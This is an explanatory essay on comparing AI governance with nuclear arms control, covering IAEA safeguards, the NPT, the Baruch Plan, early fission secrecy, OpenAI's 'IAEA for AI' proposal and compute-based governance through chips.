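# The nuclear analogy for AI governance: arms control, nonproliferation and an IAEA for AI

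## Nuclear control and the proposals to copy it for AI

The nuclear analogy in AI governance compares artificial intelligence with nuclear technology to suggest how governments might control AI. States have kept nuclear weapons under partial control for more than half a century through treaties, inspections and a specialised body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and many more could build them. People who worry that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or accident, have proposed similar agreements and agencies for AI, often under the label "an IAEA for AI", although the IAEA's powers are narrower than that label suggests. Critics reply that AI is general-purpose software that spreads easily and has no equivalent of uranium.

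### Fissile material and the treaty bargain

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs in nature in useful amounts. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Raising that share takes an enrichment plant, which today uses fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. A state must then separate it chemically from the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding. The basic physics of the bomb has been public since 1945, but most states lack the plants to produce fissile material.

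The IAEA plans its inspections around this fact. Its safeguards glossary gives a "conversion time" for each kind of material, meaning the time a state would need to turn it into finished metal parts for a weapon, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, and three to twelve months for the low-enriched uranium that fuels power reactors. Even a government with good designs is not close to a bomb until it has the right material.

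The same plants have civilian uses. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel at 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 can be rearranged to make weapon material at around 90 per cent. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a trade that accepts this overlap. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and, according to a tutorial by the NTI, a US non-profit, must conclude comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA under Article III. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and a claim to help in using it. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. That promise has no timetable, and non-nuclear states have complained about this ever since. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and any member may leave on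 three months' notice.

Exporting countries added their own controls. The Zangger Committee is a group of NPT members that keeps a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment, which members sell to non-nuclear states only if the buyer accepts safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines date from 1978, also covers dual-use equipment and software. The IAEA belongs to neither group. Supplier controls work at a chokepoint, an input so scarce and concentrated that whoever controls it controls what others can make from it.

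### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin when a state with a comprehensive agreement declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and where. The state must also send preliminary information on a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Full safeguards start only when uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, so they don't cover mines and ore mills. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military purpose other than explosives, such as submarine propulsion, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA.

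Accounting comes next. For each period the operator measures the material and inspectors check the balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The answer should be zero where a plant handles countable items such as fuel assemblies. It almost never is where uranium or plutonium flows through as powder or liquid, because every measurement has some error, and inspectors must judge whether a gap is due to measurement error or theft. At a plant that processes 800 kg of plutonium a year, a one per cent error comes to 8 kg. The IAEA calls this amount a "significant quantity" of plutonium, meaning the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in manufacture and so differs from a critical mass. For highly enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kg of contained uranium-235.

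Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera over a storage pond records whether anyone has moved fuel. A broken seal is an anomaly, which proves nothing by itself but which the IAEA has to resolve before it can conclude that nothing is missing. During visits, inspectors count items, take samples and compare the accounting records with what they find. They have to allow for cheating, and the IAEA's list of concealment methods includes false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant for the inspection.

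How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could use the material. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary sets out goals for how soon inspections should detect a sudden diversion of one significant quantity. These goals apply in states where the agency has not yet concluded that there is no undeclared material.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
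|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

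For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time. A well-prepared state that took material the day after an inspection could have the metal parts ready before the next one, though it would still have to assemble the weapon. An advisory group proposed the detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as guarantees, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. The IAEA says safeguards are meant to deter through the risk of early detection, and that absolute assurance is impossible.

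The last step is political. If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot coerce states itself, but the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. Each of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto such measures, and these are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors see much less of these five than of other states because the IAEA applies safeguards there only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements, as Nuclear Engineering International notes.

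### Where the system failed

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. Inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel and reported nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme, partly at undeclared sites and partly in buildings at its main nuclear centre that inspectors did not enter. The accounting worked as designed, but it covered only declared material and so missed this programme. Inspectors uncovered it only in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them far wider access. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash effort to extract weapon material from reactor fuel under safeguards.

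In North Korea the inspectors did find signs of undeclared work. After the country made its first declaration in 1992, laboratory analysis of the IAEA's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme until the deal broke down in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. By 2019 the IAEA could only monitor developments, evaluate available information and maintain its "readiness" to return (IAEA, 2020).

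Better inspection can help with the Iraqi problem, so the IAEA changed its methods. From 1993 it worked on ways to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 its Board adopted a model "additional protocol", a voluntary agreement under which states give inspectors more information and access to more places. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and that 137 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

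Nothing comparable has solved the problem North Korea exposed, which is what happens after the IAEA detects a violation. The IAEA also cannot inspect sites that a government will not let it enter. Five months after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but it had not resumed full inspections (IAEA, 2025). An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would copy a body that measures declared material well, searches for undeclared material only with the access states grant, and depends on the great powers for enforcement.

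### OpenAI's proposal

The best-known proposal to copy nuclear control for AI is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published in May 2023. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They argued that superintelligence, meaning systems well beyond even that, would need special treatment. They asked for the leading developers to coordinate, either through a joint project set up by governments or through an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability may grow each year. They also asked for more research on making such systems safe, and for "something like an IAEA".

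Their threshold would be a level of capability or of resources such as compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, but they gave no figure. An international authority could inspect systems above the threshold, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deploy the systems, and set security requirements. They suggested that tracking compute and energy use might make the plan practicable, which gives compute roughly the role that fissile material has in nuclear control. Companies could voluntarily start doing what such an agency might one day require, and individual countries could follow with their own rules.

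They wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to develop models below the threshold without such licences or audits. The authority would deal only with existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to each country. They argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

OpenAI's proposed authority could restrict the deployment of a product. The IAEA has no comparable power. It verifies what states do with nuclear material, but it does not license reactors or decide how many a country may run. OpenAI's post also has no counterpart to the NPT. It leaves out the terms that North Korea's case shows are hard to settle, including what states would give up, what they would get in return, and who would act if one of them refused inspection.

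In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again said that the world may need something like an IAEA for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In July he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, similarly proposes common measurements, incident reporting and American leadership. These later versions are closer to the NPT than the 2023 post was because they offer access in exchange for compliance. They also give the lead to one of the competitors, which may make the arrangement harder for the others to accept.

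### Four possible institutions

Two months after OpenAI's post, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The group, with members from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, began by listing the tasks that might need doing internationally, from safety research to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, rather than by choosing an institution. They then asked what kind of body could do each task and arrived at four kinds of body.

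One is a Commission on Frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), in which experts would establish what is known about opportunities and risks. It is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, not on any nuclear institution. The group doubted whether there was enough science to assess, because research on the risks of advanced AI was thin, while the climate panel's latest report at the time drew on 14,000 papers. They also feared that governments would politicise the work.

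Of the four, the Advanced AI Governance Organization is the closest to an IAEA. It would set safety standards, help states implement them and perhaps monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues described several levels of monitoring. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. In a stricter form, an outside body checks whether national regulators do their job, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. In the most intrusive, inspectors would search for large data centres and enter them, somewhat like inspectors under IAEA safeguards. More intrusive monitoring is harder to agree on. States would worry that others were secretly cheating and that inspectors would take sensitive information from their facilities. Ho and colleagues noted that negotiators had failed to agree on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention.

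They saw two further obstacles that nuclear inspectors do not face to the same degree. Billions of people already use AI, so someone has to draw a line between ordinary tools and dangerous ones. That line also has to keep moving, because the group cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A compute threshold that caught every dangerous model this year could miss many of them two years later, whereas the IAEA has used the same 8 kg figure for plutonium for decades.

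The third body, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would develop or buy advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it. Its nuclear precedents are the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for states whose supply fails, and the Atomic Development Authority, an international owner of dangerous nuclear activities that the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946 but that was never created. Access could serve as a reward for joining a system of control, much as access to peaceful nuclear technology does under the NPT. However, the most useful systems may also be the most dangerous, and a recipient could copy the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which is not possible with reactor fuel. The group also doubted that access alone would help countries much if they lacked infrastructure and trained people.

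The last of the four is an AI Safety Project, a large joint laboratory for safety research modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the fusion project ITER. Both grew out of nuclear science, but neither is involved in weapons control. Such a project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed, and the companies might refuse it access to their best models. Ho and colleagues did not claim that their grouping was the best, and they considered the viability of all four uncertain.

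### What scholars use the analogy for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or policy, and sorts them by the problem they address. Some study the first years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the early attempts at control. Others deal with rivalry and security between states, or with international institutions and agreements. The newest group concerns domestic safety regulation, which needs no treaty with a rival, and draws on nuclear power regulators, accident reporting and liability law. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic.

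Papers on institutions for AI often discuss the IAEA as a model, and most of them stress its limits. Hatz reports the usual objections: the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, AI develops faster than institutions can respond, private companies lead the field, and no event has created agreement on the danger as Hiroshima did. Many of these writers advise against copying any single institution whole, and several would combine parts of different ones.

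Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison, arguing that much of its value does not depend on the two technologies being alike. She finds three such uses. First, nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing a dangerous rivalry and explaining how the rivalry over AI differs. Second, nuclear history supplies warnings. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that developers should not put off safety work in the belief that they can keep their lead secret. Third, bold proposals from the past widen the range of options that people are willing to discuss. Statesmen in the 1940s considered handing atomic energy to an international authority, so an equally drastic plan for AI is at least a legitimate subject for discussion.

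The defence is partly persuasive. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations for AI, so her sample is mostly people who already thought the comparison worth making. Her three uses of the analogy also require different degrees of similarity. A warning from the past applies only if whatever caused the failure is present again, so it depends on similarity, and Hatz grants that some common ground is necessary. Using the analogy to widen the imagination requires hardly any similarity, but it gives no reason to think that a bold plan would work.

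The following sections consider three kinds of evidence on whether the likeness is close enough. Historical cases can show what states accepted or refused and under what conditions, although the cases are few and nobody can rerun them. Technical comparison can establish whether AI has anything that inspectors could count, seal and watch, but governments could still refuse to admit them. Strategic theory and the diplomatic record since 2023 help in judging whether governments would want such control. The theory predicts how rivals will behave, and the record shows what they have agreed to so far.

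## What the history of nuclear control shows

Attempts to control nuclear weapons began before anyone knew how to build one. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in London, realised that an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction, and he patented the idea in 1934. The War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016). The patent made little difference. Szilard's campaign in 1939 and 1940 to keep fission research out of journals mattered more, and it is relevant to AI because AI researchers also have to decide whether to publish work that others could misuse.

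### Szilard's secrecy campaign

German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, in December 1938. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep quiet about the subject. Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, and promised to cable him if American physicists agreed on a plan. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March 1939 the French team published that fission does release neutrons.

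The Columbia group had found the same thing. Germany had just occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi, outvoted by Szilard and Edward Teller, agreed to hold back the group's papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider scheme in which physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, a team in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

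Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and his team feared losing credit and funding if others published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. A misleading news report had persuaded them that the Washington team's work had already revealed the secret. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

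Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactors. Louis Turner of Princeton had unknowingly described the plutonium route to a bomb in a paper, and Szilard persuaded him to hold it back. Fermi reluctantly kept secret a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. In June two Berkeley physicists published a discovery closely related to Turner's idea, and the protests over it helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a committee that reviewed fission papers before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government participation.

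The graphite measurement is the secret most likely to have mattered. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it and came to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. However, Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently didn't notice.

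In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, Katja Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. She added that this may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for other reasons (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

Ord is more sceptical about secrecy because it failed to keep Soviet spies out once the bomb had become a government project. By one Soviet estimate, they obtained about 10,000 typewritten pages. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its bombs, passed on detailed documents about the plutonium weapon. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Secrecy was also a clue in itself, since Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that an American project existed when prominent physicists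 stopped publishing in journals.

Ord infers from this record that an AI developer with security as good as that of Los Alamos would still lose key ideas to rivals within about two months to two years. He concedes that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including many recruits who sympathised with communism, and that no other power in the race spied nearly as well. Ideas may therefore leak to an ordinary competitor more slowly than he estimates.

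The two verdicts are compatible. Grace was mainly judging whether scientists can keep results from rivals who read journals, while Ord was warning about rivals who recruit insiders. An AI laboratory that withholds a paper may delay the first group but do little about the second. Even the delay requires every capable laboratory to take part. Ord connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one party can act alone, so the party most optimistic about the consequences decides for everyone. Fermi avoided it by accepting a majority vote, but Joliot-Curie had not taken part in the vote and had no reason to respect it.

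OpenAI tried something similar on a small scale in 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it for disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in stages. In August two recent graduates published their own copy of the full-size model, and in November OpenAI released the original, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 it disclosed neither the architecture nor the training data of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. Other developers let anyone download their model weights. Companies now keep more secrets than in 2019, but they have no common rule like Breit's. His scheme could compensate physicists by recording who had made a discovery first, but such a record would not replace the revenue a company loses by holding back a model.

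### The plan for international ownership

Some of the scientists who built the bomb wanted to prevent an arms race by sharing control of it. In 1944 Bohr urged telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. Roosevelt was receptive, according to Ord, but Churchill rejected the idea. Ord thinks that, in hindsight, the plan had little downside because Soviet spies were already supplying the bomb's secrets.

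The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, turned the idea of international control into a specific plan. The report argued that inspection alone would fail if countries ran their own nuclear industries, because inspectors would have to tell lawful work from preparations for a bomb in the same plants. It instead proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and operate every dangerous plant, leaving safer activities to nations. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not need to judge intent. The authority would also spread its plants among countries. If a government seized those on its territory, other states would know at once and have time to respond before it could produce bombs.

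Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, kept international ownership but added punishment for violators, which he insisted no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed keeping the veto and reversing the order, so that states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards.

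Each side proposed an order of steps that put the risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to outsiders while the United States still had its monopoly on the bomb. Under Gromyko's, the United States would disarm first, relying on a promise that nobody could yet check. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition blocked the plan from taking effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

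Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty later succeeded because both superpowers had become vulnerable and shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They conclude that rivals in AI are unlikely to see a scheme as fair if it preserves one country's lead.

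A more pessimistic possibility is that Soviet leaders saw no reason to give up a weapon they expected to have soon. Ord notes that by October 1945 the Soviet Union had a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. If this explanation is right, concessions on the veto would not have saved the plan. If unfair terms were the problem, better terms might help an AI agreement succeed, but if the Soviet Union wanted its own bomb regardless, an AI agreement may have to wait until neither leading country expects to win.

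The United States and Britain also tried to keep their lead by controlling uranium, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. Ord observes that low-grade ore was too abundant for this to work in the long run, so the chokepoint lasted only until others developed alternative supplies.

### How far norms slowed proliferation

The decades after 1946 are more encouraging. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws on them to argue that control of military AI is possible but limited. He thinks norms can counter or slow proliferation once institutions support them, and that organised experts can bring about arms control, but he is much less hopeful about accidents.

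Part of the evidence for norms is that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than was once feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, but today only nine do. Sweden considered building a bomb and decided against it. South Africa built six and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. A norm can work by changing how governments see their own interests. Once most states had promised not to build the bomb, a government that wanted one had to deceive inspectors or leave the treaty, and its opponents at home could point to the promise.

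It is hard to say how much of this restraint the norm produced. The United States protected West Germany and Japan, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. Bombs were also expensive, and supplier controls made some of the equipment hard to buy. These pressures coincided with the norm, often in the same countries. The record is good evidence that proliferation isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence that a norm would slow it without guarantees, threats and scarce materials.

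A norm for military AI would also cover less clearly defined conduct. A nuclear test is unmistakable, while an army can add AI to a targeting system with a software update. Hatz notes that scholars, including Maas, tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI has so many civilian uses. Norms would therefore have to apply to particular military uses, and other governments would have to be able to recognise violations.

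The ban on cluster munitions shows what a norm can achieve without the largest military powers. A group of willing states negotiated it through the Oslo process and adopted it in 2008. AMC Insights (2026) counts 111 signatories, argues that the treaty has damaged the reputations of those who use the weapons, and recommends the same method for autonomous weapons. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2023 the United States supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine. The treaty has made the weapons less respectable but has not kept them out of a major war. A similar result would be modest for a military AI system that gave its users a large advantage.

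### What experts achieved

Maas's second lesson concerns "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who share an understanding of a problem and can bring it to governments. In the late 1950s, American strategists and scientists developed the idea that enemies could make each other safer by limiting weapons. The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced how this idea spread to the US government and then to Soviet officials. The idea underlay the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which both sides limited their defences so that neither could strike first and expect to escape retaliation.

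The Pugwash conferences were one place where scientists from both blocs could discuss arms control proposals in private, without committing their governments. They grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, and the first took place in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. In 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested placing sealed, automatic seismic stations on each other's territory to detect underground nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December.

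That is fairly strong evidence that an idea from the meetings reached the top of a government, but much weaker evidence that Pugwash changed the outcome. The two governments failed to agree on the number of on-site inspections, and the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions. Experts could supply workable options, but political leaders decided when to use them, and both governments had other reasons to want a treaty, including public alarm about fallout and the Cuban missile crisis. Much of the case for Pugwash's influence also comes from people who took part, who naturally remember the proposals that succeeded.

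The closest counterpart to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. At their 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Pugwash also began with the two sides agreeing on what to fear. So far, no technical proposal from the dialogues can be traced into a negotiation between governments, as the proposal for seismic stations can. Private companies also employ many of the leading AI specialists and own the systems those specialists would want to limit, a difficulty that Pugwash's physicists mostly did not face.

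Contact between experts can spread safety methods too, but within limits. According to Hatz, a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding compared American efforts to share nuclear safety techniques with Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex techniques required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Similarly, an AI scientist may be able to explain a general principle safely at a conference but be unable to help a rival apply it.

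### Normal accidents and human control

Maas's third lesson is a warning based on the theory of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory applies to systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators cannot fully observe or understand, and tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack to keep a failure in one part from quickly affecting the next. In such systems, small faults can combine into a large accident before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the way the system works, even when everyone is careful.

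Nuclear forces had both properties. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, cites research on how warning satellites, bombers on airborne alert and command centres were so interconnected that minor technical faults could grow into major false alarms. He argues that AI systems can be even more vulnerable. Machine-learning systems are opaque, designers can't test them against every situation, and operators may not recognise near misses they should learn from. In finance, cyberspace or combat, software may also act faster than a person can intervene.

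Adding safeguards doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Each sensor or automatic shutdown is another part that can fail or interact unexpectedly with the rest, and a reliable safeguard can make operators trust the machine too much. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and shot them down. Maas reports that operators who were formally in control authorised wrong requests out of habit. In his 2019 article, he therefore calls assurances of "meaningful human control" over military AI largely inadequate. Requiring a person to approve each attack gives little protection if that person has seconds to decide and sees only what the system displays.

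Maas allows for exceptions. People have time to notice errors when decisions take effect slowly, as in criminal sentencing. Organisations also have reason to share what they learn from accidents when everyone wants the system to be safe, as in health care. Neither condition holds on battlefields, where opponents try to deceive each other's systems and fear of falling behind pushes armies to deploy their own before testing them enough.

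The nuclear record supports only part of this argument. There have been many false alarms and accidents with weapons, but no accidental nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. His decision is evidence that a human can stop an error when he has a few minutes and reason to doubt the machine. Normal accident theory explains why such alarms recur, but it doesn't predict how often they will become disasters. It is also hard to refute, since its supporters can attribute a long period without catastrophe to luck. For AI, the theory is a good reason to ask how much time and information an operator has, and to reduce complexity through better engineering, but it doesn't establish that human control is useless everywhere.

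### Other weapons and the single nuclear case

Attempts to control other weapons can help test these lessons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines many historical attempts to ban or regulate weapons and concludes that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible but that control may be possible in specific cases. A related article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), separates the desirability of control from its feasibility. States find a limit desirable when a weapon's military value seems small beside its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and danger to political stability. Feasibility depends partly on whether states can agree clearly on what restraint means and verify compliance.

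The history of poison gas shows that horror at a weapon is not enough to prevent its use. The 1899 Hague declaration banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas, yet both sides used gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, the main European armies had large stocks but mostly did not use them, because each side expected retaliation and doubted that gas would bring a decisive advantage. Rules for submarines failed because following them was too dangerous. A 1936 protocol required submarines to put a merchant ship's crew in a place of safety before sinking it, but a submarine that surfaced to do this lost its main protection, and navies soon abandoned the rule in wartime.

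Verification matters less in some of these cases than nuclear history suggests. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and the ban has largely held without inspectors. But few armies had much use for such lasers. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also lacked inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. An unverified ban may be enough when states hardly want a weapon, but they have more reason to cheat when it is valuable and they can develop it in secret. Many military uses of AI fit that description, which supports Scharre and Lamberth's preference for narrow limits. According to Hatz, Hickey (2024) concludes similarly from the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles that inspectors need a technical way to distinguish permitted systems from forbidden ones.

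Comparing nuclear weapons with other weapons helps to identify conditions for successful control, but the cases differ in many ways at once, and none of the other weapons combined the bomb's destructive power with its dependence on a scarce material. Within nuclear history, comparison works better for technical questions than for political ones. Ord calls the wartime race "something of a natural experiment", because five powers tried to build the bomb and their results show which steps were hardest. Political questions offer fewer cases to compare, since there was only one attempt to set up international control in 1946 and there has been only one worldwide nonproliferation system.

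No one can know whether the 1946 plan would have succeeded without Baruch's demand on the veto, or how many states would have the bomb today without the NPT. More than eighty years without nuclear war may be due to treaties, deterrence, luck or a mix of these. Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe recognise the problem of arguing from a single case. Ord warns against basing expectations about AI too closely on the bomb, and suggests also studying technologies that developed through gradual, dispersed work, such as semiconductors.

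## How chips, inspection and safety engineering compare with the nuclear case

Semiconductors, which Ord recommends studying alongside the bomb, are the part of AI that most resembles fissile material. How closely they resemble it depends on facts about chips, software and inspection equipment, which are easier to check than governments' motives.

### What critics say AI lacks

Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that IAEA methods would not work for AI. They note that inspectors can detect tiny amounts of fissile material from the distinctive traces it leaves, while AI is mostly software that developers design for use throughout society. They conclude that AI would be difficult, if not impossible, to contain, especially as open-source models spread.

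In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere. They add that even one old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI's value rises gradually with performance. If a slightly weaker model is good enough for intelligence analysis, logistics and autonomous weapons, restricting only the best models leaves much of the military benefit uncontrolled.

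Klyman and Piliero (*AI and the A-bomb*, 2024) add that no setting or capability separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They contrast this with a "hard line" between civil and military nuclear work, which slightly overstates the difference, since enrichment plants can serve both. But inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and there is no corresponding measure for an AI model. Governments also don't lead AI development. In 2023 they built two notable machine-learning models, while companies built 51.

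The most serious difference is that model weights can be copied. Someone who steals them has the finished product, while someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain fissile material.

### Chips as the scarce input

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues accept that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control, but argue that compute is different because it comes from physical chips with four useful properties.

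Large groups of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and most large data centres are easy to find on satellite images. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds one can stop others from using it, and quantifiable, since inspectors can count them and look up their speed. Few firms make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. By comparison, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

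In this version of the analogy, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The data centre takes in data and produces a trained model. Chips are more like centrifuges than like uranium, but the analogy is still imperfect. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they might detect nuclear material, and the data centre's product is a file rather than a physical material.

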